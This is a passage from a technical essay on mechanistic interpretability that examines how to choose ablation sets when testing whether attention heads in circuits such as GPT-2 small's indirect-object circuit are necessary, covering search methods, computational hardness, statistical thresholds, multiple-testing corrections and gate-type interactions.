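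The main danger is that the analyst can keep trying different sets until a head passes. The criterion allows this, and a large effect is real however many sets were tried. But if an analyst tries enough sets, random variation between sentences could produce a small change for a head that does nothing. The analyst may also be tempted to decide what counts as a high score only after seeing the results. Wang and colleagues list one K for each head and don't report any they tried and rejected, so a reader can't tell how many sets they tried.

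This concern applies less to the 13 class-rule heads than to the other 13. Once the classes are fixed, the rule determines K, which leaves little room to adjust it for a particular head. All but one of the class-rule heads score at least 12% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues drew up the classes themselves, but they based them on attention patterns and path patching rather than on these scores. The scores are therefore fairly strong evidence that the circuit uses those heads.

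The evidence is weaker for heads 5.9, 5.8, 11.9 and 9.0, whose sets were specially chosen. Head 5.9 has a large enough effect that a few unreported attempts with other sets would hardly matter. The evidence for 11.9 and 9.0 is much weaker, because Wang and colleagues departed from both the class rule and the removal sequence to test them and found a change of only 0.04.

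## Choosing the set K by search

Choosing K by hand requires small classes that the researcher trusts. The largest class in the GPT-2 small circuit has eight heads. In bigger models a class can have dozens, and ablating all but one may damage the circuit too much for the last head to make any difference. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) and used measurements to choose K instead.

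They studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks about one of them, ending with words such as "Box F contains the". The model has to name the right object. Using path patching, they found 90 heads in four groups, which they later pruned to 72:

| Group | What the heads do | Heads found | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
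| Value Fetchers | Attend to the correct object and copy it to the output | 50 | 40 |
| Position Transmitters | Pass on where the correct object is | 10 | 7 |
| Position Detectors | Work out where the correct object is | 25 | 20 |
| Structure Readers | Collect information about each box's part of the prompt | 5 | 5 |

Their F is accuracy on 500 prompts, with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated.

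### Ranking heads in pairs

To test a head v, Prakash and colleagues follow these steps:

1. For every other head u in v's group, measure F with u ablated, and again with both u and v ablated.
2. Compute the difference, F(C \ {u}) − F(C \ {u, v}).
3. Rank the heads u from the largest difference to the smallest, and take up to the top 30% as K.
4. Ablate K, measure what v contributes, and drop v from the circuit if its contribution is below 1% of the accuracy that remains without it.

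The difference in step 2 is the signed version of v's minimality score for K = {u}. If u has nothing to do with v, the difference equals the effect of removing v alone. It is larger if u can substitute for v, because v matters more once u is gone, and smaller if v relies on u. The list should therefore have v's substitutes at the top and its partners at the bottom, so K can be chosen from the top.

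For a Value Fetcher, 30% of the other 49 heads is 14 heads. Prakash and colleagues didn't use the whole class because removing a large class lowers accuracy too far for any single head to restore it. Their completeness results support this. Ablating all 40 of the Value Fetchers they kept took the circuit's accuracy to zero, and ablating either group of position heads took it to 2%, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. With only one of the 40 Value Fetchers left in, accuracy would probably still be close to zero, so nearly all of them would fail the test if K were the rest of the class.

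The procedure requires fairly little compute. Ranking the four groups takes 90 measurements with one head ablated and 1,580 with two, and testing each head with its final K takes another 180.

### What the pruning removed

The 72 remaining heads reach the full model's accuracy of 66%. Prakash and colleagues also ran the procedure on Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, and cut both circuits from 200 heads to 175. The pruned Goat-7B circuit scores 81%, against 82% for the full model. The heads they removed were not needed for the circuit to do well by itself.

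It is less clear whether those heads fail the conditional test. Each failed with only one K, and some may have had substitutes that the ranking missed. When Prakash and colleagues ablated the 40 Value Fetchers from the whole model, the model still got 19% of prompts right, while the circuit got none. They suggest that backup heads or other missing heads explain the gap. Some of those could be the ten Value Fetchers they had pruned, which still run in the whole model. Repeating the completeness test on the original 90 heads would help settle this.

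The search is also limited to components in v's own group. Induction Heads 5.8 and 5.9 in GPT-2 small passed with a K from a different class, which this search couldn't have found.

Prakash and colleagues also keep only heads that help with the task, whereas the original score counts harmful heads too. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) notes that a search that builds a circuit by adding heads that improve accuracy may similarly leave out heads like the Negative Name Movers. K can contain only heads in the circuit, so leaving out harmful heads also limits which sets a researcher can try later.

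Finally, the procedure ranks heads one at a time but ablates them together. Ablating fourteen heads that each expose v a little may do so much damage that v can't contribute anything. A simple safeguard would be to keep the higher of v's scores for the full K and for the best single u.

### The greedy algorithm for completeness

Wang and colleagues had already used a greedy search, but for the completeness test. The search starts with an empty K. Each round draws ten random heads not yet in K, computes |F(C \ (K ∪ {u})) − F(C \ K)| for each head u, and adds the head with the highest value to K. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest completeness gaps, including sets from intermediate rounds.

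Their main text and Niels and Iván both describe this search as maximising the completeness gap, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|. But the formula in the printed algorithm is the minimality score of u, which doesn't involve the whole model M. If the printed version is right, M matters only at the end, in choosing which sets to keep. The formula could be a misprint, or the search could have used the circuit's change in performance as a stand-in for the gap.

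Neither version searches for the K that best reveals a particular head's effect. The printed version looks for the head with the largest effect at each step, so it would rarely select weak heads such as 9.0. But each round also gives ten heads a minimality score for the current K, and a researcher could record each head's best score across all the runs without extra computation.

Wang and colleagues list four of the sets they found, all of which mix classes. Two of them contain Induction Head 5.8 and both Negative Name Movers, the same combination they chose by hand to test 5.8. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a search can find mixed-class sets without anyone having to guess them.

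### A greedy search for one component

Changing the objective gives a direct search for a fixed v. In each round, it adds the component that makes v's score highest:

```
K ← empty set
best_K ← K
best_score ← |F(C \ {v}) − F(C)|

while C contains a component that is neither v nor in K:
    for each such component u:
        score(u) ← |F(C \ (K ∪ {u, v})) − F(C \ (K ∪ {u}))|
    w ← the component u with the highest score
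    K ← K ∪ {w}
    if score(w) > best_score:
        best_K ← K
        best_score ← score(w)

return best_K, best_score
```

In a 26-head circuit, the first round tries 25 sets, the second tries 24, and so on, for a total of 325. Each set needs two measurements, so testing one head takes at most 650. Testing all 26 heads takes at most 16,900, or just under 16,000 if the tests share their first-round measurements. Stopping after five rounds lowers the maximum per head to 230.

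The search works well when v has one substitute. In the earlier example of two chains joined by OR, it finds a good K for a1 in the first round. Pairwise ranking also works there, because ablating one component is enough to disable the other chain.

### Three substitutes

Both methods break down when v has two independent substitutes. Suppose that x, y and z can each do the task alone, so F is 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise. Testing x gives:

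| K | F with K ablated | F with K and x ablated | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {y} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {z} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {y, z} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating x has no effect unless both y and z are ablated too. Pairwise ranking only tests sets containing one head, and these all score zero, so all the heads tie. If x belonged to a group of 50 heads and K contained 14 of the other 49, chosen at random, K would include both y and z only about 8% of the time.

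A greedy search that stops when the score no longer improves would stop immediately and report that x is unnecessary. The version above continues, but if it breaks ties at random, its choices are random until it happens to add y or z. It then finds the other in the next round, provided it hasn't already ablated something x needs. If x depends on ten other heads, the search succeeds only when it adds y or z before any of the ten, which happens one time in six.

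The class rule solves this case with a single K if x, y and z are in the same class. A search over hundreds of sets can therefore do worse than a reasonable guess about which heads do the same job.

### Random sets and small sets

Random sampling doesn't rely on the score rising gradually. If K includes each of the other heads with probability one half, it contains both y and z a quarter of the time, so 11 random sets give a more than 95% chance of finding a good one. But if x depends on ten other heads, K also has to exclude all ten, and only one set in 4,096 works. Making the sets smaller, by including each head with probability one sixth, raises the success rate to about one in 220.

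For three substitutes, it's better to try every K with at most two heads. In a 26-head circuit, there are 1 + 25 + 300 = 326 of these, exactly as many as the full greedy search tries if we count the empty set, and {y, z} is guaranteed to be among them. The tested heads can also share far more of the measurements:

| Method | Sets tried per head | Values of F for all 26 heads | Finds {y, z}? |
|---|---|---|---|
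| Hand choice by Wang and colleagues | 1 | 33 | Yes, if x, y and z share a class |
| Pairwise ranking over the whole circuit | 25 single heads, then 1 set | 403 | Only by luck |
| Greedy search | 326 | Up to about 16,000 | Only by luck |
| Every K of up to two heads | 326 | 2,952 | Yes |
| Every K | 33,554,432 | 67,108,864 | Yes |

Four substitutes would require K to have three heads, which raises the total for small sets from 2,952 to 17,902. Greedy search can reach much larger sets, so it makes sense to start it from the best pair. Trying many sets can produce a high score by luck, so a researcher should choose K on one batch of sentences and measure the final score on another.

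Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, enumerated sets of up to three components in small image classifiers to find blocking sets, whose removal breaks the behaviour. If removing x, y and z breaks the behaviour but removing any two of them doesn't, each of the three passes the conditional test with the other two as K.

To save time, Hadad and colleagues skip any set that contains a blocking set they have already found. This is safe if adding components to a circuit never makes it less faithful. The GPT-2 small circuit doesn't meet that condition, since it matched the full model more closely without its Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. A researcher using this method on that circuit would need to check the skipped sets too.

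### Larger groups of substitutes

Real heads are rarely perfect substitutes, which can make the search easier. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that are given an image but sometimes answer from prior knowledge that conflicts with it. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single-head ablation changed the answer. Judged by answers alone, the heads look like an OR gate, but ablating them individually still reduced the prior answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A greedy search using logits could therefore rank the heads, while one using accuracy might produce only ties. This is a reason to doubt rankings based on accuracy, including the one for Llama-7B.

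The amount of redundancy also varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched directly for large groups of substitutes in Gemma-9B. They wanted a set of heads in which any ten are enough to restore a quarter of the lost performance. (The K in their title is the number ten, not a set of ablated heads.) They first ablated blocks of five neighbouring layers to find which layers mattered. Within those layers, they restored random groups of heads and discarded the worst group if it fell below the threshold. If the worst group passed, they halved the group size and continued until they reached ten.

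The conditional test would need a very large K for a set like this. As long as ten other heads are working, removing v can't push performance below the threshold. If the set had 60 heads, K would have to include at least 50 of them. Trying every pair would not find a large enough K, and neither would a greedy search that stopped after five rounds.

A researcher could also use the model's weights to propose K. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides heads into communities and ablates them whole and in part. In Pythia-2.8B, one community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it destroys 97.1% of the measured effect. Ablating a random set of the same size from the remaining heads destroys only 2.9%. A random control like this would be useful for checking any K, but a community this large is a poor choice for K because almost none of the effect would remain when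 v is tested.

### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

Some papers already publish results for pairs of heads, but the heads they call "redundant" may not be the substitutes that a search for K is meant to find. Ablating substitutes together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as it did for the Name Movers and their backups.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses "redundant" for the opposite pattern, in which ablating two heads together does less damage than the sum of ablating each alone. It covers all 15 pairs of six heads in a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For the most redundant pair, the separate damages add up to 2.244, but ablating both heads does only 0.732. Ablating at least one of the heads alone must therefore do more damage than ablating both. Ablating the second head partly repairs the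 harm from ablating the first, so these heads aren't filling in for each other.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy in language models, follows the same convention. Ablating its six highest-priority heads together had only 17–24% of the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The paper interprets this as the heads compensating for one another, but compensation should have made the joint effect larger than the sum.

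Prakash and colleagues rank pairs in the right direction. For a fixed v, their difference equals v's single-removal damage plus the excess of the joint damage over the sum of the two single-removal damages. Since v's single-removal damage is the same for every u, the ranking depends only on the excess. The pairs that the jet-tagger paper calls most redundant would rank at the bottom.

### How hard the search can get

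There is probably no fast method that finds a good K in every network. To see why, suppose a network has components x1 to xn and v, each of which outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated. The rest of the network, which stays intact, computes "φ and v", where φ is a logical formula in x1 to xn. Choosing K means choosing which of the x components to set to 0. Ablating v then changes the output only if φ is true, so v passes the conditional test for some K exactly when some choice of values makes φ true.

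Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that v fails requires proving that no choice works, and there may be no short proof. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result about showing that a decision system doesn't need one of its inputs.

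Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed related problems in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, treating each neuron as a component:

- Finding a small circuit that is enough to reproduce the network's output on one input is NP-complete. Requiring it to work on every input makes the problem harder still.
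- Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input is also NP-complete.
- Finding a small "necessary" set, meaning one that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, is NP-hard. They also rule out efficient approximation in all five senses they considered.
- Checking that the output on one input survives the ablation of every group of up to k neurons from a chosen set H is hard in general, but manageable when H is small, even if the network is large.

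The result about H is the most useful for choosing K. Trying every subset of a class of eight heads takes 256 measurements, while a class of 50 would take about 10^15. Narrowing the possible substitutes before searching will therefore probably help more than a cleverer search over the whole circuit.

These are worst-case results, and the search could be easier in a particular trained model. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that helps, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against this.

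## Deciding whether a change is large enough to count

After choosing K and measuring v's score, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the score is high enough. Two papers use a 1% threshold, but they calculate the percentage so differently that a head can pass easily in one and fail in the other.

Wang and colleagues divide the absolute change in F by the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and report that every head reaches at least 1%. This describes the lowest scores they found, and they don't say they would have rejected a head below it. For Prakash and colleagues, 1% was a real cutoff, which removed 18 of the 90 heads they had found in Llama-7B. Their score is:

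(F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))) / F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))

This keeps the sign of the change and divides it by the performance that remains after v is removed. Here are both calculations for some of the heads in GPT-2 small:

| Head | F before | F after | Absolute change, % of 3.56 | Signed change, % of F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22 | 321 |
| 5.8 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7 | 6 |
| 11.9 and 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 10 |
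| 9.6 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6 | −9 |
| 10.7 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26 | −23 |
| 11.10 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 22 | −20 |

### What to divide by

Ablating backup head 11.9 or 9.0 along with its K lowers performance by 0.04 more than ablating K alone. This drop only just reaches 1% of the full model's performance, but it is about 10% of what remains after K is ablated, because K accounts for most of the circuit's performance. The same drop would be less than 2% of the intact circuit's 2.62. Measured as a share of what remains, both heads rank above Induction Head 5.8, whose effect is six times as large.

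Dividing by the remaining performance makes some sense if K was chosen to disable most of the circuit, because no single head could then restore much of the original performance. But a more destructive K also gives the same drop in F a higher score. The score has no upper limit, and it is undefined if F falls to zero. If F is a logit difference, it can also go negative, which reverses the sign of the score. If ablating a head lowers F from 0.5 to −0.1, the head is clearly helpful, but its score is −600%. Prakash and colleagues avoid negative values by using accuracy.

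Dividing by 3.56 makes scores easier to compare across different sets K, but the published values are too coarse to confirm that heads 11.9 and 9.0 reach 1%. Wang and colleagues rounded both values of F to two decimal places, so the true change could be from 0.03 to 0.05, or 0.8% to 1.4% of the full model's logit difference.

### Heads that make performance worse

Under the signed rule, 23 of the 26 heads pass, and Name Mover 9.6 and the two Negative Name Movers fail. The 1% cutoff makes no difference here, because all 23 heads that help score at least 6%.

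The result for head 9.6 is odd for a Name Mover. The backups may be overcompensating for its loss, as Rushing and Nanda sometimes saw in other models. Head 9.6 might still pass the signed rule with a different K, such as one that also includes the backups.

The right rule depends on what the researcher claims about the circuit. If the claim is that its heads produce the correct answer, harmful heads don't belong in it, and a signed rule is appropriate. If the circuit is meant to explain the model's actual behaviour, including its confidence, it should include the Negative Name Movers, because it is overconfident without them.

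Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads in Llama-7B also reduce its accuracy. When they kept only the heads from the circuit they had found in Goat-7B and ablated the rest, Llama-7B got 77% of prompts right, compared with 66% for the whole model.

### How many answers is 1%?

At 66% accuracy, the Llama-7B circuit gets 330 of the 500 prompts right, so a 1% change in that number is 3.3 answers. In practice, a head passes if removing it loses at least four correct answers.

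As accuracy falls, a head has to change fewer answers to pass. Once 100 or fewer answers are still correct, changing one is enough. Ablating either group of position heads leaves the pruned circuit with only 10 correct answers, far fewer than guessing would give, so one answer is a 10% change. Limiting K to 30% of a group makes such a large drop in accuracy less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A change of four answers is exact for those 500 prompts, since rerunning the model would give the same outputs. But another 500 prompts of the same kind might not show a similar change.

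Suppose that removing v changes 20 answers, 12 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The net loss is four, so v passes. But if removing a head had no average effect on accuracy, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the head would still pass, with a net loss of four or more, about 25% of the time. Even if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 16, above the usual 5% cutoff.

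More prompts would help. If removing v changes 4% of answers, as in this example, a 1% drop in accuracy would be twice its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) with about 3,750 prompts.

### Noise in logit differences

Logit differences are more sensitive than accuracy, but they also vary between sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual sentences from the indirect object task. An edge's effect varied strongly from one sentence to another. They note that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits.

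For the conditional test, the relevant noise is the variation in v's effect across sentences, with K already ablated. If this effect has a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error over 500 sentences is 0.045, so a score of 0.04 could easily come from a head whose average effect is zero. Taking the absolute value also biases the score upward, because errors in either direction make it positive. A head with an average effect of zero would score 0.036 on average, which is about 1% of 3.56.

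If the standard deviation were 0.1 logits, a score of 0.04 would be about nine standard errors from zero and almost certainly real. A standard deviation that small is possible for heads 11.9 and 9.0, because little of the circuit is left running when they are tested. Wang and colleagues don't report standard errors for their scores, so we can't tell which case applies.

Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling. The researcher draws sentences at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one, then recalculates the score. The spread of scores over many repetitions estimates the noise. In the conditional test, both values of F should use the same resampled sentences, so variation affecting both equally cancels out.

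### The best of many sets

Noise matters more when a researcher tries many sets and keeps the highest score. Each measured score is the true effect plus error, and the highest score is likely to be one whose error was large. If all 326 sets had a true effect of zero and their errors were independent, the highest score would typically be about three standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.045, that is roughly 0.14, or 4% of the full model's logit difference. The errors are not independent, because the sets share heads and sentences, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

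The ranking that Prakash and colleagues use to choose K has a similar problem. It places heads higher when removing them seems to make v matter more, and some heads may rank highly because of noise. If the final test uses the same prompts, part of that noise will carry over into v's score.

Measuring v's final score on new sentences solves both problems, because the errors that made K look good in the search don't carry over. New sentences are easy to generate for the indirect object task because they come from templates. But new sentences from the same 15 templates would share any peculiarities of those templates, so holding back a few whole templates for the final test would be stricter.

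Alternatively, the researcher can use the same data but require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, usually 0.05, by the number of tests. The required score rises slowly:

| What the researcher tries | Tests | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One K for one head | 1 | 2.0 |
| Every K of up to two heads, for one head | 326 | 3.8 |
| Every K of up to two heads, for all 26 heads | 8,476 | 4.5 |
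| Every K for one head | 33,554,432 | 6.0 |

These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, which is less reliable for very small probabilities.

New data is usually the better option. Even if the researcher has to split a fixed set of sentences in half, the larger standard error only raises the requirement from 2.0 to the equivalent of 2.8 on the full set, which is still well below 3.8. However, choosing K from half the data makes the search less accurate.

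Bonferroni can be too strict when tests overlap. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) covers a similar problem in causal inference, where an algorithm tests whether two variables are related after accounting for many sets of other variables. Many of these tests are partly redundant, so the paper corrects for fewer tests, which gave a small improvement over Bonferroni when data was limited. The same adjustment would make little difference here, because treating the 326 sets as 163 independent tests would lower the requirement only from 3.8 standard errors to 3.6.

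Whether to correct for the number of heads tested depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a particular 20 of the 26 heads are necessary should correct for all 26 tests, because each one is another chance for a false pass. The claim that all 26 are necessary needs no correction, because it requires every head to pass. If one head is unnecessary, the researcher would make this claim wrongly only if that head passed, which has at most a 5% chance in a test at the 5% level.

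Running multiple tests also sets a minimum number of sentences. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests how neurons in small classifiers affect one another, notes that with B inputs, a one-sided signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 2^−B. By this formula, 8,476 tests would need at least 18 sentences. Detecting a real effect usually takes many more. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 13 inputs, but an even chance of detecting the effect takes about 70.

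These methods are not yet standard for circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports that there is no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is minimal, and suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits.

### Choosing the rule in advance

A researcher could also try several pass rules and keep the one that gives the best result. Testing on new sentences prevents this only if the researcher chooses the rule before looking at them.

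*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter when researchers search for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The study combined different search methods, ablation methods, metrics and thresholds, all taken from published code, and fixed the analysis plan in advance. It converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Using the same metric throughout reduced this only to 59%.

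A fixed cutoff like 1% that seems lenient for one metric can be very strict for another. Mahale used a threshold that depended on the metric, and it rejected 0.3% of analyses under one metric, 68% under logit difference and 78% under a third. Fixing which prompts were sampled barely changed the disagreement rate, so the choice of method mattered far more than sampling noise in that study. The study didn't include the conditional test, but a researcher running that test should also choose the metric, sign, denominator and cutoff before measuring any scores.

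### Comparing with edges that shouldn't matter

None of these steps shows what score to expect from an irrelevant component. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, criticise Wang and colleagues for having no such comparison, and propose a test that provides one. It works on edges and keeps K empty:

1. Remove one edge from the intact circuit. Measure the absolute change in the score on each example, then average these changes.
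2. Add a random path from the model's input to its output, including at least one edge that the circuit lacks. Remove one of the new edges and measure the change in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 1,000 measurements, or 10,000 for the two circuits in GPT-2 small.
4. Check whether the original edge has a larger effect than 90% of the added edges. If it falls significantly short of this, call it unnecessary. The significance level is 0.05, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

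Wang and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging. Step 1 takes it before, so opposite effects on different examples can't cancel out. But this also means that almost any edge that disturbs the output will score above zero, however many examples are used, so its score needs to be compared with those of other edges.

The test also treats an edge as necessary unless there is good evidence against it, whereas the conditional test counts v as necessary only if there is good evidence for it. This difference matters little in practice for the GPT-2 small circuits. With 10,000 added edges, the standard error on the 90% figure is only about 0.3 percentage points, so an edge that falls even slightly short will usually fail. However, this error covers only the random choice of added edges, and the test doesn't account for how scores might differ on other task examples.

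### Which circuits fail

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Both passed, as did a circuit that continues repeated text in a two-layer model.

Both GPT-2 small circuits, the indirect object circuit and the greater-than circuit, failed. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from each circuit cumulatively, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

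Because they removed these edges together, the edges can't simply have been compensating for one another, or performance would have dropped once all of them were gone. But some, such as edges from backup heads, may be substitutes for edges that were still in place, and could pass the conditional test. The 20% figure therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues that every head has some effect for at least one K. The figure is also for edges rather than heads, and a necessary head can have unnecessary edges.

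The paper contradicts itself about whether the docstring circuit, which fills in argument names in Python documentation, passes the test. The main text says it does, but the appendix says only the repeated-text circuit and the two compiled circuits do. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the added edges, and a single unnecessary edge is enough for a circuit to fail.

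The appendix is probably right, because it describes the results edge by edge, while the main text only summarises them. The summary's caption also mistakenly reverses the meaning of the ticks, so the compiled circuits would appear to fail. We should therefore count the docstring circuit as a fail unless a rerun shows otherwise. Shi and colleagues have published their code, which can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card.

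The main text's explanation is that the added edges in the docstring model all had effects close to zero, so the circuit could pass even though some of its edges could be removed without affecting faithfulness. Whether or not this is what happened, an edge with a tiny effect can still have a larger effect than 90% of added edges if theirs are even smaller. This kind of comparison should therefore be combined with a minimum effect size.

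### A proposal for using the comparison with K

The same idea could be extended to the conditional test. The following procedure is a proposal for the 26-head circuit, using heads instead of edges:

1. Choose K for head v on one batch of sentences.
2. Measure v's minimality score for that K on a new batch.
3. Pick a head r from outside the circuit and restore it at the token positions where the circuit uses v. With K still ablated, measure how much this changes performance, |F((C ∪ {r}) \ K) − F(C \ K)|.
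4. Repeat step 3 for each of the 118 heads outside the circuit.
5. Pass v if its score is higher than those of at least 107 outside heads, which is just over 90%, and also above a minimum size chosen in advance.

This would make the score of 0.04 for heads 11.9 and 9.0 easier to interpret. That score is large if restoring a typical outside head changes F by 0.01 with the same K ablated, but not if the typical change is 0.05.

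If the researcher measures v's score on the same sentences used to search for K, each outside head needs its own search. Otherwise, v's score would be the best of many attempts, while each outside head's score would come from a single attempt. Trying every K of up to two circuit heads would take 41,536 extra measurements for the 118 outside heads. If the researcher measures the final scores on a new batch of sentences, they can skip these searches and check only whether v stands out for the chosen K.

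With only 118 heads to compare against, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 119, or 0.8%. A Bonferroni correction for 26 heads would require 0.19% or less, so no head could meet it. Using edges would provide a much larger comparison group, since Mahale counts 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small.

The main weakness is that some outside heads may be relevant, such as the weaker backups that Wang and colleagues left out. Restoring them when K contains the Name Movers could have a real effect on F, which would raise the standard v has to meet. The 90% rule allows for up to 11 such heads. If there are more, a necessary head could fail the test.

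## How the result changes with K

The same component can score zero with one choice of K and pass the test easily with another. In a circuit of three components, we can list every score and see when this happens.

### Every K in a three-component circuit

In the backup example by Niels and Iván, A does one half of a task, either B1 or B2 does the other, and each half adds 0.5 to F. Each component has four possible sets K:

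| Tested component | K | F with K ablated | F with K and the component ablated | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | {B1} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | {B2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | {B1, B2} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | Empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | {A} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | {B2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | {A, B2} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score for A is the same for every K. The score for B1 depends only on whether K contains B2. The scores for B2 are the same as those for B1 with the names swapped.

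B1 and B2 get the same scores even though only B2 is a backup. F is 1 whichever of the two is missing, so you can't tell from the scores which one is the backup.

### Single and conditional scores in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues list only one K for each head, but we can work out a second score for heads in classes of two. Previous Token Head 2.2 was tested with K = {4.11}, so its row gives the circuit's performance with only 4.11 ablated, which is 1.75. The intact circuit scores 2.62, so 4.11 has a single-removal score of 0.87. The same calculation works for three other heads:

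| Head | Score with K empty | Score with the other head of its class as K |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 (Previous Token) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 (Previous Token) | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 11.10 (Negative Name Mover) | 0.51 | 0.80 |

All four heads have clear effects even with K empty. Ablating the other head first raises their scores by between 11% and 57%.

These figures assume that every row of the published list used the same sentences and settings. If we instead used 3.10, the intact circuit's value in the faithfulness test, head 4.11 would score 1.35 when removed alone, and ablating 2.2 first would lower that score instead of raising it. Head 10.7's score would still rise, from 0.17 to 0.94. Using 2.62 makes more sense because it comes from the same list, but the small increases for the Previous Token Heads are weak evidence that they can substitute for each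 other.

### OR, AND and addition

Two components, u and v, can combine in three simple ways, each with its own pattern of scores:

| Arrangement | F | v's score with K empty | v's score with K = {u} |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 if either works | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 only if both work | 1 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.5 for each one that works | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When v and u form an OR, each can substitute for the other, so ablating v has an effect only if u is in K. When they form an AND, ablating v has no effect if u is in K, because ablating u has already made the behaviour fail. When their contributions add, ablating u doesn't change v's score. In the three-component circuit, B1 and B2 form an OR that does half the task, and this half is added to A's half.

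We can measure where a real pair falls by subtracting the damage v's removal does in the intact circuit from the damage it does after u's removal:

[F(C \ {u}) − F(C \ {u, v})] − [F(C) − F(C \ {v})]

For components that help with the task, the result is positive for OR, negative for AND and zero for addition. For components that make performance worse, the signs for OR and AND are reversed. Swapping u and v never changes the result, which is why both Previous Token Heads gain 0.10 and both Negative Name Movers gain 0.29. Each pair of matching gains is thus one piece of evidence.

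The effects of the Previous Token Heads seem mostly additive. The Negative Name Movers overlap more, possibly because 11.10 suppresses the correct name more strongly when 10.7 is missing. Head 10.7 can't respond to the loss of 11.10 because it is in an earlier layer. As with B1 and B2, the two scores rise equally even if only one head can compensate for the other.

Pairwise interactions alone don't determine the result for a larger K. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in v's effect after ablating K is the sum of v's interactions with every non-empty subset of K. If K consists of y and z, the sum has three terms, one for v and y, one for v and z, and one for all three together. When v, y and z are perfect substitutes, a case where greedy search fails, both pairwise terms are zero and the whole effect comes from the three-way term.

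### Sorting a circuit's edges into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted edges in GPT-2 small into OR, AND and ADDER gates, where a gate consists of edges leading into the same component. They searched for each circuit twice. The first search replaced edges' values in a normal run, which can miss OR edges. The second restored edges' normal values in an altered run, which can miss AND edges. They labelled an edge AND if only the first search found it, OR if only the second did, and ADDER if both did.

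The labels were checked on the indirect object task by removing one or two random edges from a gate and measuring how much the model's output changed, with 30 repetitions for each receiving component. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. This is a small version of the conditional test, since the extra damage from removing the second edge is that edge's score when K contains the first.

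The results also support setting K to the rest of v's class. When Chen and colleagues matched the gates to the head classes that Wang and colleagues had described, OR gates almost always received edges from components with the same function, while AND gates typically received them from components with different functions. This choice of K should therefore include most of v's substitutes and leave most of v's partners working.

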